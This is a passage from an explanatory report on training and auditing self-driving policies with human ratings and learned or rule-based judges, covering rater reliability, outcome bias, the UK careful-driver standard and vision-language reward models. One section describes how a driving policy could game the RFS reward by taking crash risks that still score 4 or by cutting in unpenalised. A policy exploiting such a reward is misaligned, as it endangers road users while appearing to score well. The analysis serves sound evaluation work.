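*The Ethical Decision Head*, from August 2026, went further and trained a policy on moral comparisons. The judgements came from only two people, both from a college population and with no training in ethics. The driving was also much less realistic. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios of unavoidable collisions and coded each as a list of 40 numbers. In each scenario, the policy chose only whether to keep going, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers used the CARLA simulator only for illustration.

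The researchers scored the policy by how often it chose the action with the fewest casualties. When trained with the raters' feedback, it did so in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When they removed the feedback and trained it directly on a reward they had designed, the figure peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the policy had faithfully learned ethics as people practise it.

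A training failure would explain the result at least as well. The policy trained on feedback never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of all the scenarios and always choosing it would have scored 50%. A preference for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain why the policy would avoid swerving left but not right. The researchers themselves also report that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the raters' answers.

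Even if the raters did favour self-sacrifice, they hadn't necessarily made a mistake. They were asked which action was more ethically appropriate, not which would kill fewer people, so the accuracy score counts a difference in values as an error. With two raters there is also no majority when they disagree, and the researchers didn't report how often they disagreed.

### The careful and competent driver

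A government can set a standard in public and answer for it, instead of calculating one from votes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The phrase comes from the existing legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

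The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on that draft, proposes a standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers, not higher. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it.

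The draft contains ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. One is that cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which protects minorities in a way that averaging doesn't. Another is that data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This affects whose driving a developer can use to show that a car is safe.

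The draft has no numerical target because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. The department also did not find an agreed definition of "careful and competent". The draft relies on behaviours that an assessor can check, and British officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar assessment, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner. Trained people therefore still have to judge the driving, but they start from a published standard.

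The law requires the principles to be written, but they are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of a minister's letter to Parliament, gives late 2027 as the date for the full system of regulation. According to the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), as of June the government had not listed any vehicle as self-driving under an older Act of 2018.

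Passenger services can start earlier under a separate permit. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government issues these permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, which has not yet published its criteria. UN News (2026) describes new international rules that require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

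A public standard can also break the deadlock between the passenger, the cyclist and the following driver. Under the first draft principle, cars should follow the Highway Code, which advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. If the close pass leaves less than that, it is ruled out, and the wide pass beats waiting by two votes to one. The principles don't specify when to pass wide and when to wait. Careful and competent drivers do both, depending on how far away the oncoming car is, so someone still has to judge whether it was far enough away to pass.

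## How far human judgements of driving can be trusted

Developers can measure the reliability of human judgements in two ways. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same judgement of the same driving. Test-retest consistency is how often one person gives the same judgement when shown the same clip again. Low scores show that something is wrong or that the raters want different things. Even high scores on both measures don't prove that the judgements are right, because raters can make the same mistake, such as misreading speed on a screen.

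### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 clips.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 clips, which sounds good. But each of them accepts 90% of everything, so if both had answered at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 82 clips anyway (81 accepted by chance and one rejected). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how automated vehicles could explain their actions, gives it as

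κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low figure is a fair warning. Rater A rejected ten clips and rater B confirmed only five of them, so a developer who hired these two to find bad driving would get two rather different lists.

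Kappa also depends on the mix of clips. If the raters had accepted 45 together, rejected 45 together and disagreed on ten, the raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Driving data are usually lopsided. In *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether human driving in difficult scenes was reasonable, and 15.3% of the resulting two-second samples counted as failures. Two people who called failures at random at that rate would agree 74% of the time. It helps if developers publish the whole table, not just one percentage.

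A developer can measure test-retest consistency by slipping some clips in twice. The result also helps explain why raters disagree with each other. If raters change their answers on 20% of repeated clips, two raters with identical standards should disagree on about 20% of clips. If they actually disagree on 35%, inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement, and their standards probably differ. Twenty repeats per rater are too few to tell, since four changed answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%.

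Repeated items need some time between them, or raters will remember their earlier answers. *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving* describes a study in which 40 people experienced the same late-braking approach to a truck three times in one session and three times in another, about two months later. The researchers repeated it partly to see whether people got used to it. This complicates any repeated item, because a rater who is calmer the second time hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

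### Published figures on driving

There are few published figures on how closely people agree when they rate driving. Xu and colleagues describe trained raters and a scoring rubric for Waymo's rare scenes but don't report how often the raters agreed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a second rater would have given a path rated 8 the same score or a 5.

Song and colleagues had only one annotator, so they couldn't measure agreement between annotators, but a later review of their data gives some indication of it. Sun and colleagues examined the pairs that Song's team hadn't discarded as ambiguous and still found many with no clear winner, often because both paths were safe and the only difference was that one car crept forward while the other stood still. They kept 862 pairs. If they started from all 1,166 test pairs, they discarded about a quarter of the preferences that one expert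 had considered clear.

The most direct evidence comes from Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*. They ran a simple emergency-braking program on drone recordings of real traffic and collected the moments when it would have braked. Three people with a background in automotive engineering watched overhead replays of 204 of these moments. On a five-point scale, they rated whether a driver would want the car to intervene, whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have happened without the intervention and whether the braking was correct.

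All three engineers gave the same answer 69% to 73% of the time, depending on the question. Krippendorff's alpha, which extends kappa to several raters and ordered scales, ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. Betschinske and Peters describe 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable and above 0.80 as strong, so the engineers' agreement was borderline acceptable.

A fifth question was whether the engineers agreed with a second program's verdict on each event. It had the highest share of identical answers, 76%, but an alpha of only 0.12, because nearly all the answers were "strongly agree" and chance alone would produce most of that agreement, as with the 100 clips. Disagreement was concentrated in the events that mattered, those where the program's verdict was that a collision would have happened. At least one engineer was neutral or disagreed with the verdict in 21 of these 36 events, compared with 15 of the other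 168. All 15 involved passing a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user with little room.

Other studies measured agreement on related tasks. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled features of driving scenes. *See2Refine* (2026) had people rate the signals an automated vehicle gives to people outside it through a pair of eyes or a light bar. *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults* used a standardised 50-minute road test, and *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments* reviewed similar tests. Some of these studies give an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from what is rated rather than who rates it.

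| What people judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a scene has a stop sign | Kappa | 0.93 |
| Traffic density | Kappa | 0.69 |
| Visibility | Kappa | 0.33 |
| A vehicle's eye signals | Intraclass correlation | 0.13 |
| A vehicle's light-bar signals | Intraclass correlation | 0.09 |
| An older driver's safety, on the road | Intraclass correlation | 0.94 |
| A driver's total score on one test, closed road | Correlation | 0.84 |
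| The same test, open road | Correlation | 0.74 |

People agree about stop signs but not about how well a driver can see. The results of road tests are encouraging. In *Prediction of Driving Safety in Individuals with Homonymous Hemianopia and Quadrantanopia*, two back-seat raters who didn't know which drivers had lost part of their field of vision agreed perfectly with the specialist in the front about who passed.

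Assessors who follow a protocol and sit in the car for a whole drive can evidently agree very well. Their task was easier in one respect, because drivers with medical conditions range from safe to dangerous, while two paths from a decent policy may differ by only half a metre. The studies also don't separate the effects of training, the protocol and being in the car, so a developer can't tell which of the three to pay for.

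### The driving people want and the driving they do

A company might try to please its customers by making each car drive like its owner. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this on 15 students in a simulator with a projection screen, steering wheel and pedals, but no motion. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session they rode as passengers through parts of it, grouped into four tasks, and experienced each task in four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

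The researchers did not tell the students that one of the driving styles was their own. They changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed the recorded steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky braking. After each ride, the students rated how much they would like the style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving.

On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), but they thought they were choosing their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% had identified the wrong one. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they thought was theirs (0.86), but the style they thought was theirs correlated much less with how they actually drove (0.40). One student, watching a replay of their own driving, complained that the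 car left more room than they would have left.

Blind guessing among four styles would be wrong about 75% of the time, so the students did have some idea of how they drive. The 0.86 could also arise because people first decide which ride they like and then assume it resembles their own driving. The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The test also seems to treat each student's answers on the four tasks as independent, which makes 15 people look like a larger sample.

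People can misjudge both the driving they experience and their own driving. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only 34.4% of participants correctly classified one of the driving styles they had just experienced in a simulator. *Stroke survivors show an overestimation of their on-road driving performance* found that participants rated their own driving higher than did a driving expert who knew nothing about them.

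*Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) describes a survey of 352 people at Florida Atlantic University. Most wanted a car that drove less aggressively than they did, while those who trusted the technology wanted one that drove like them. But the respondents described their own driving from memory. If they were as wrong about it as the students in Basu's study, those who wanted a car that drove like them could be disappointed by one built to match their recorded driving.

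The remedy is to have people ride in several unlabelled driving styles and judge each one, rather than rely on their demonstrations or their descriptions of themselves. The wording of the question also matters. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, found no agreed definition of "comfortable" or "natural" driving, so they defined comfortable driving as driving that causes no uneasiness and natural driving as driving closest to the participant's own.

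Their 24 participants rode in a moving simulator and gave a score from −5 to +5 at 24 points along each drive. They found a recording of a defensive human driver more comfortable than one of an aggressive driver. However, participants who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire rated the aggressive style as more natural. A developer who asked only how natural the driving felt could therefore give these riders a rougher ride than they would find comfortable.

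### Knowing what happened next

In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge decisions other people had made about medical treatment and gambles. The students had the same information as the decision maker, plus the result. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. Those who were asked said that results shouldn't count, but results still affected their ratings.

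The evidence that knowing the outcome distorts judgement comes from medicine and gambling, but raters in driving studies can often see the outcome too. Waymo's raters can skip ahead to see what other road users did. The engineers in Betschinske and Peters' study watched at least five seconds of traffic after each braking decision. They needed to see where the other car went to answer some of their questions, such as whether a collision would have happened. But hindsight can only distort their judgement of whether braking was reasonable given what the car could detect at the time.

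Seeing a program's classification may also change people's judgements. The engineers first judged each event without knowing how the program had classified it, then said whether they agreed with the classification. Two of the three were closer to the program the second time, and the third hadn't moved on average. The engineers may have learned from the program's classifications or deferred to them. The shift is only suggestive, because the two questions were slightly different.

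Telling raters to ignore the outcome probably won't work, since Baron and Hershey's students already believed they should. A safer method is to stop the clip at the moment of decision, collect a score, then play the rest and collect another. A developer needs the first score to judge the decision and the second to judge the result. A policy that passes a cyclist on a blind bend should get a low first score even if no collision follows. The second score can reflect a collision that the rater didn't foresee. It is still unclear how much this method would change the scores of driving clips, but a developer could find out by showing half the raters the full clip from the start.

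### What a screen leaves out

Two cars travelling at 10 metres per second brake for one second, one at 2 metres per second squared and the other at 4. The first covers 9 metres and the second covers 8. Someone watching on a screen could easily miss that one-metre difference, but a passenger in the second car feels twice the force.

People miss even events that are visible. Betschinske and Peters told their three engineers to flag any recording in which the outlines of two road users overlapped, which usually meant a fault in the data. There were 38 such events. Each engineer caught between 50% and 97% of them, and all three missed the same one. In three other cases, an engineer mistook a near miss for an overlap. The engineers saw the road users from directly above as simple rectangles, and they could watch for longer and consult plots of the movements. Judging a cyclist's clearance from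 a dashboard camera is harder.

One remedy is to show people the car's measurements alongside the video. For *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of driving styles, an auditor checked 240 automatic labels such as "hard braking" by watching a minute of video beside traces of the car's signals. The auditor was unsure about 12 labels and agreed with 93% of the rest. For "large headway", a generous distance to the vehicle in front, the auditor confirmed 21 labels, rejected four and was unsure about five. A person still has to decide how long a measured gap must be to count as large. The auditor also saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement more likely, and the study did not compare these results with judgements made without the traces.

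A simulator that moves can restore some of the missing sensation, though more movement isn't always better. In *The Impact of Physical Motion Cues on Driver Braking Performance*, about 24 people rated how closely each motion setting resembled a real car. Mild motion scored 3.57 out of 5, full motion 2.65 and no motion 2.30.

People's sense of realism isn't a reliable guide to the right motion setting for a simulator either. The drivers in *Fidelity Assessment of Motion Platform Cueing* rated one level of motion as the most realistic, but at that level they pumped the brake pedal and stopped so hard that it would have been very uncomfortable in a real vehicle. A developer should therefore compare braking in the simulator with braking measured on the road before trusting anyone's judgement of comfort in it. The simplest way to get a final judgement of comfort may be to put the rater in a real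 car.

### What a single score means

A clip can be frightening for a moment or mildly worrying throughout. Suppose the perceived risk in two six-second clips, scored from 0 to 10 each second, is as follows.

| | Risk in each second | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief scare | 2, 2, 8, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Sustained tailgating | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |

When raters score only the most dangerous moment in a clip, two clips can both get an 8 even if the risk rises and falls differently in each. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 such scores from 2,164 people watching scripted motorway scenes, then tried to recover how the feeling of risk rose and fell. Their method places a curve with a quick rise and a slow decline at each scripted manoeuvre, such as a neighbouring car braking,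 and adjusts the heights of the curves until their sum fits the scores.

The researchers checked their reconstructed risk curves against a separate simulator study in which 25 people reported risk continuously with a handset. In nine events that the researchers had held back, the reconstructed curve was off by an average of 0.29 points on the ten-point scale and had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the reported one. That's a good result, but all nine events involved a merging car that brakes hard. Manoeuvres on ordinary roads aren't scripted, so a developer would have to detect them first or give raters a handset.

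People also use rating scales differently. In Betschinske and Peters' study, one engineer gave a neutral or "somewhat" answer 32 times when judging whether the braking was correct, while the other two did so three and 11 times. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found larger differences among people rating images for beauty. Each person's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. The raters agreed more when they compared two images.

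Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, released a set of human ratings that shows this in more detail, although the ratings were of simple simulated robots, not cars. Eight people rated clips of an arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopper, or both. They could choose how many grades to use, and used between four and 12. They could also add a lower grade if they saw a worse clip. They often gave different grades to clips with similar returns under the standard reward, though this isn't necessarily inconsistency, since people may care about things that the standard reward leaves out.

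The researchers' remedy, called R4, is to learn only from the order of each person's grades. The program takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by the return that the reward model predicts, and calculates

loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted rank − grade)²

where n is the number of grades. Suppose a person grades three clips 0, 1 and 2, and the model puts the first two in the wrong order. The loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67, and it falls to zero when the order is right. Nothing in the formula depends on how far apart the person thinks a 1 and a 2 are.

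The researchers trained separate policies on each person's ratings, using 100 ratings per robot. The hopper averaged 1,410 points with R4, compared with 724 for an earlier method that needs fixed boundaries between grades. R4 also did better with the arm. It works even when people grade carelessly, as long as better clips get higher grades on average. This is good evidence that a developer can learn from people who use rating scales differently, at least when training on one person's ratings at a time.

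To combine several people's scores, a developer can convert each score into a percentile of that rater's own scores. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) did this with ratings of how ready drivers looked to take control, and the raters' scores then agreed more closely. Unlike subtracting each rater's average, this method corrects for raters who use only the middle of the scale. But percentiles discard the absolute level of the scores, so if a policy drives badly in every clip, the least bad clip still lands in the top percentile. To judge whether a car is fit for the road, a developer has to include some fixed points, such as clips that an experienced panel has already passed or failed.

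### Judging decisions or adding up rewards

Even a perfectly careful rater can mislead a reward model that misunderstands the question they answered. The usual model, described earlier with the Bradley–Terry formula, assumes that people prefer the trajectory with the larger sum of rewards. Bradley Knox and several co-authors call this sum the partial return, because a clip shows only part of a trip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), they proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the driving fell short of the best available from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results,

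regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the highest return that the car could earn from that situation onwards.

In this example, a car earns 1 point per metre in each of two ten-second clips. In clip A, the road is clear and the car could travel at 10 metres per second, but it drives at 6. In clip B, the car follows a cyclist at 5 metres per second because steady oncoming traffic makes passing impossible. For simplicity, we assume that neither car's choices in the clip affect what it can earn afterwards.

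| | Clip A: dawdling | Clip B: waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 60 | 50 |
| Best possible in the clip | 100 | 50 |
| Regret | 40 | 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return and clip B has the lower regret. If ten points count as one unit, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A when they judge by partial return, and that 98% will prefer B when they judge by regret.

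Suppose the raters do prefer B, and the developer fits a model that adds up rewards. To match that preference, the model must assign something in clip B a larger reward than ten extra metres. The obvious candidate is the cyclist, so the model may learn a bonus for following one. A car trained on that bonus may hang back when it could pass safely, even though no rater asked for this.

Knox and his co-authors tested the two readings on people who compared short trips in a delivery task on a simple grid. Regret predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it produced policies that better matched people's preferences. The task was much simpler than traffic, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over. A later paper from the same group, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), found that assuming the wrong reading often does limited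 harm. The model then tends to score the best action near zero and anything worse below zero, which still favours the best action. But a small constant error in those scores can cause trouble, much as the missing zero point does when trips differ in length.

Replacing return with regret is hard because, to calculate regret, the developer has to know the best possible driving from every starting point, which is what the training was supposed to find. The rater needs to know it too. Someone who doesn't notice a safe gap in the oncoming traffic will think that waiting was faultless. The version of the regret formula that allows for unpredictable traffic also leaves out luck. If another driver runs a red light and hits a car that did nothing wrong, the return is very low but the regret is zero. The judgements of a rater with outcome bias would fall somewhere between those predicted by the return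 and regret models.

Much of the conflict disappears if both clips begin at the same moment, as Waymo's rated paths and Song's pairs do. V(start) is then equal for both, so the two readings can disagree only because of how the clips end. This can still happen if the clips are too short. After five seconds, a passing car might have gained 45 metres but be facing an oncoming vehicle, while a waiting car has gained 25 metres and is safe. Letting both clips run until the pass is over would fix this, but raters would then see the outcome again.

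Developers can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and co-authors brought people's choices closer to a given preference model by teaching them the model, showing them the quantities it uses or rewording the question. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but the developer still has to choose a good model, because raters trained to judge by distance covered would learn to prefer the car that drives slowly on an empty road.

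## Using models in place of human judges, and auditing them

Raters can't score every plan a policy produces in training, so developers use software instead. The software may reuse scores people have already given, predict the scores they would give, or apply rules that don't rely on ratings.

### Training on existing ratings

Waymo's RFS scores new plans against paths that people have already rated. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used this score directly as a reward. Its policy is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, in this case a list of future positions. The model first learned from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare scenes from Waymo. During reinforcement learning, it then generated eight plans for a scene, RFS scored each one, and training made the plans that scored above the group's average more likely.

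This gets a lot of use out of a little human work. At five minutes a scene, people could rate the 479 scenes in about 40 hours. Training ran for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 32, so it required scores for at least 64,000 plans, or more than 130 per scene.

Poutine won Waymo's 2025 competition with an RFS of 7.986. AutoVLA, a similar model whose reward was distance to the recorded path, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than AutoVLA, mainly because Poutine's reward matched the competition's measure. But the reward explains little of the gap between their final scores. Poutine scored 7.91 before it trained on RFS, so that step accounts for only about 0.08 of the 0.43-point gap. HMVLM, a third model of the same type, scored 7.736 without reinforcement learning. The three models also differed in their training data and prompts, which probably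 explain much more of the gap than the reward.

Even the 0.08 is uncertain, since two of Li and colleagues' planners differed by 0.05 because of the random seed alone. Rowe and colleagues did see an improvement when they trained on 416 of the rated scenes and tested on the other 63. This is encouraging, but the test was small.

RFS and distance from the recording are only weakly related, which is still a good reason to prefer RFS as a reward. HMVLM was near the top on RFS but worse than many entries on distance, so training a policy to reduce that distance won't reliably produce plans that raters like.

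### What a policy could exploit in RFS

The minimum score of 4 can reward a policy for taking dangerous risks. Suppose a policy can't tell whether the opposite lane is clear. Waiting behind the cyclist scores 7 either way. Passing scores 10 if the lane is clear, but if it isn't, the car crashes and still scores 4. On average, passing scores higher than waiting whenever the lane is more than 50% likely to be clear. If a crash scored 0, the threshold would rise to 70%, which is still far too low to be safe.

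Each scene has only three rated paths, so a sensible fourth way round an obstacle can score as badly as a crash, and training then discourages it. Open-loop scoring also lets a policy cut in front of another car without consequences.

There is no evidence that Poutine learned any of these tricks. But Rowe and colleagues both trained and evaluated it with RFS, so a successful trick would have looked like better driving. The score also has little room left to rise through better driving. On the validation scenes, the recorded driving scores 8.13, and Poutine scored 8.12 before training on RFS. A policy that scores well above 8.13 may drive better than the recorded car or may just fit the formula better, and a developer would need another test to tell which.

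### Reward models and their labels

A trained reward model can score scenes that nobody has rated, but how closely it reflects human judgement depends on its labels. The reward model in *The Ethical Decision Head* learned from two raters' choices, and the scorer in *Improving While Deployed* learned from drivers' takeovers. Other reward models learn from formulas. Yang and colleagues report that the one in *IRL-VLA* (2025) learned from labels based on EPDMS, the extended version of NAVSIM's rule-based score, which adds checks for lane keeping, driving direction, traffic lights and consistency between successive plans.

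*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used machine-generated labels. A simulator calculated whether each path led to a collision or left the road, and a large vision-language model judged whether it ran a red light or crossed a solid line. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels from a single camera image, the car's motion and the proposed path. The smaller model matched the labels 80.6% of the time on collisions and 97.6% on traffic law. The traffic-law figure measures agreement with the larger model, which may itself have made mistakes.

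The team used the small model as a reward and tested the resulting policies in closed-loop simulation. For all three measures, higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Simulator rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus learned scores for navigation and traffic law | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

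Training with the learned reward improved the driving score about three quarters as much as training with the rules. That makes the learned reward useful for recordings that lack the exact object positions the rules need. Comfort fell sharply with every reward, even though the rules include it. Nearly every path in the data got full marks for comfort, so training had almost no differences to learn from.

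The same model was much less useful for choosing between decent plans. A perfect judge picking the best of four plans would have raised another policy's PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0, but the learned reward raised it only to 90.5.

### Two vision-language judges

Song and colleagues built DriveCritic to choose the better of two paths in scenes where fixed rules work poorly. EPDMS, for example, penalises a car for staying more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if the car is going round a stopped lorry. DriveCritic receives three camera views, an overhead map showing both paths, the car's motion, and the EPDMS scores for lane keeping and progress. It writes out its reasoning, then picks a path.

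None of DriveCritic's training answers came from a human annotator. For 2,626 of the 4,564 training pairs, the team assumed that the human driver's path was better. GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938, and it agreed with the human annotator on 82% of test pairs of the same kind. GPT-5 also wrote explanations for 1,100 pairs. DriveCritic first learned to imitate these explanations, and was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices.

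In DriveJudge, by Sun and colleagues, a vision-language model selects which of seven rules suit the scene, and ordinary code calculates the score from those rules. For example, a car that crosses the centre line to get round roadworks might score 1 for progress, time to collision and comfort, but 0 for lane keeping. With equal weights, the average is 0.75, but it rises to 1 if the model switches lane keeping off.

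The model learned when to switch rules off from people's judgements of recorded human driving. If people called a clip reasonable and a rule gave it a low score, training treated that rule as irrelevant to the clip. This could happen even with the collision rule. The prompt describes collisions as always critical, but the scoring formula lets the model switch that rule off. A developer who used DriveJudge as a reward would be wise to keep the collision rule on at all times.

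### What the agreement figures measure

The table shows how often each method chose the same path as the test label. The first row is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Method | Song and colleagues' 1,166 pairs | Sun and colleagues' 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the human driver's path | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
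| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | not tested | 82.8% |

DriveCritic easily beat EPDMS and GPT-5 at matching the annotator's choices, but always choosing the human driver's path would have done slightly better. DriveCritic doesn't know which path that is, so its task is harder. It could still be useful in simulation, where there may be no human path to copy. EPDMS scored 41.4%, worse than random guessing, partly because the researchers had selected scenes where they expected it to fail, so this score is a poor guide to how it would do in ordinary traffic.

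DriveCritic also changed its choice in 18.2% of pairs when the researchers swapped the labels A and B. Given its accuracy in each order, this means it was right in both orders for about 67% of pairs. A developer could ask every question in both orders and send the pairs with inconsistent answers to a person. The remaining answers would be right about 82% of the time on this test.

DriveJudge's 82.8% is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues say that GPT-4 labelled the pairs and people verified them. Song and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that one member of their team annotated the whole test set. If GPT-4 suggested the labels, the figure partly measures one model's agreement with another, because people may have let doubtful labels stand. If it didn't, the figure measures agreement with one expert.

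Sun and colleagues also removed 304 pairs that they considered ambiguous, which makes the test easier. DriveJudge chose correctly in 714 of the remaining 862. On the full set, its agreement could be anywhere from 61% (if it got all the removed pairs wrong) to 87% (if it got them all right).

The published totals suggest that the annotator had preferred the human driver's path in every pair that Sun and colleagues removed. Each pair includes that path, so a measure of distance to it always chooses it. This measure agreed with the annotator in 70.53% of the 862 remaining pairs, or 608. In the original set, the annotator had preferred the human's path in 912 pairs. The difference is 304, which is exactly the number of pairs removed.

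Song and colleagues' data also contain exactly 304 pairs in which the paths differed only in progress and the annotator preferred the human's slower path. If these are the pairs that were removed, the faster path is the right answer in all 199 remaining pairs of this kind. EPDMS always chooses the faster path in such pairs, so removing these 304 errors would raise its agreement from 41% to 56%, very close to the reported figure.

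DriveJudge would also do poorly on the missing pairs. Both paths in each pair have full marks for everything except progress, so the faster one wins if that rule is on, and they tie if it is off. The slower path can win only if the model switches progress off for that path alone. This is an inference from totals, and Sun and colleagues say they searched manually for pairs with no clear winner and removed them. But until someone tests DriveJudge on all 1,166 pairs, its lead over DriveCritic is doubtful.

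Sun and colleagues' other test gives better evidence. People labelled 1,083 short clips of human driving as reasonable or unreasonable, one clip at a time. If one clip of each kind is picked at random, DriveJudge gives the reasonable one the higher score about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS. Without extra training, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did so 49% and 57% of the time, though newer general models may do better. The team had again chosen clips that the rules scored badly, which puts EPDMS at a disadvantage.

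The choice of judge hardly affected the ranking of whole policies. When Sun and colleagues scored eight planners on NAVSIM with both EPDMS and DriveJudge, the two rankings differed only in the order of third and fourth place.

### Simulator rules called preferences

Some methods with "preference" in their description use no human raters. DriveDPO, by Shang and colleagues, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. People often pick the better answer when DPO is used to train language models, but DriveDPO uses a formula instead.

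The policy samples 1,024 paths for a scene. The winner is the path with the best combination of PDMS and closeness to the human driver's path. The loser is the path closest to the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3. In an emergency stop, the loser might be a path that brakes almost exactly as the driver did but stops a metre too late. The loss for each pair is

L = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l))])

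Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the policy gives the winner and loser, π₀ is a fixed earlier version of the policy, β is 0.1, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry curve. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

Training on these pairs raised PDMS from 88.8 to 90.0. Since PDMS also helped choose the winner of each pair, it was likely to rise whether or not people would prefer the driving. The trained model also achieved a driving score of 62.0 in a closed-loop test, compared with 59.9 for the best rival listed, which provides some outside support.

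Shang and colleagues' experiments also show how much the human recordings contributed. Before the DPO stage, a policy trained only on the rules scored 87.2, while one trained on both rules and recordings scored 88.8. The rules-only policy made more progress but drove aggressively and was worse at avoiding collisions, even though its training explicitly rewarded avoiding them.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EMPlan, which doesn't need pairs. EMPlan takes the quarter of paths closest to the human driver's and sorts them with a rule-based reward. Paths that score above −0.6 are "desirable", paths that score below −1.0 are "undesirable", and the researchers describe those in between as safe but suboptimal. If a path avoids collisions and stays on the road, its reward is mainly the natural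 logarithm of its PDMS.

The PDMS example for the cyclist scene gave 0.79 for waiting, 0.83 for a rough pass with a safe margin and 0.42 for the same pass without one. Without a small term for closeness to the human's path, these scores become −0.23, −0.18 and −0.88. The first two count as desirable. The third is classed as safe but suboptimal, although the pass leaves too little time before a possible collision, so "safe" may be the wrong description.

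EMPlan's PDMS rose from 88.3 to 89.6, again on a test that uses the rules it trained on. Both teams acknowledge that their methods depend on a simulator. Rule-based labels are easy to produce and consistent, but calling them preferences wrongly suggests that people made the judgements.

### Waymo's Critic

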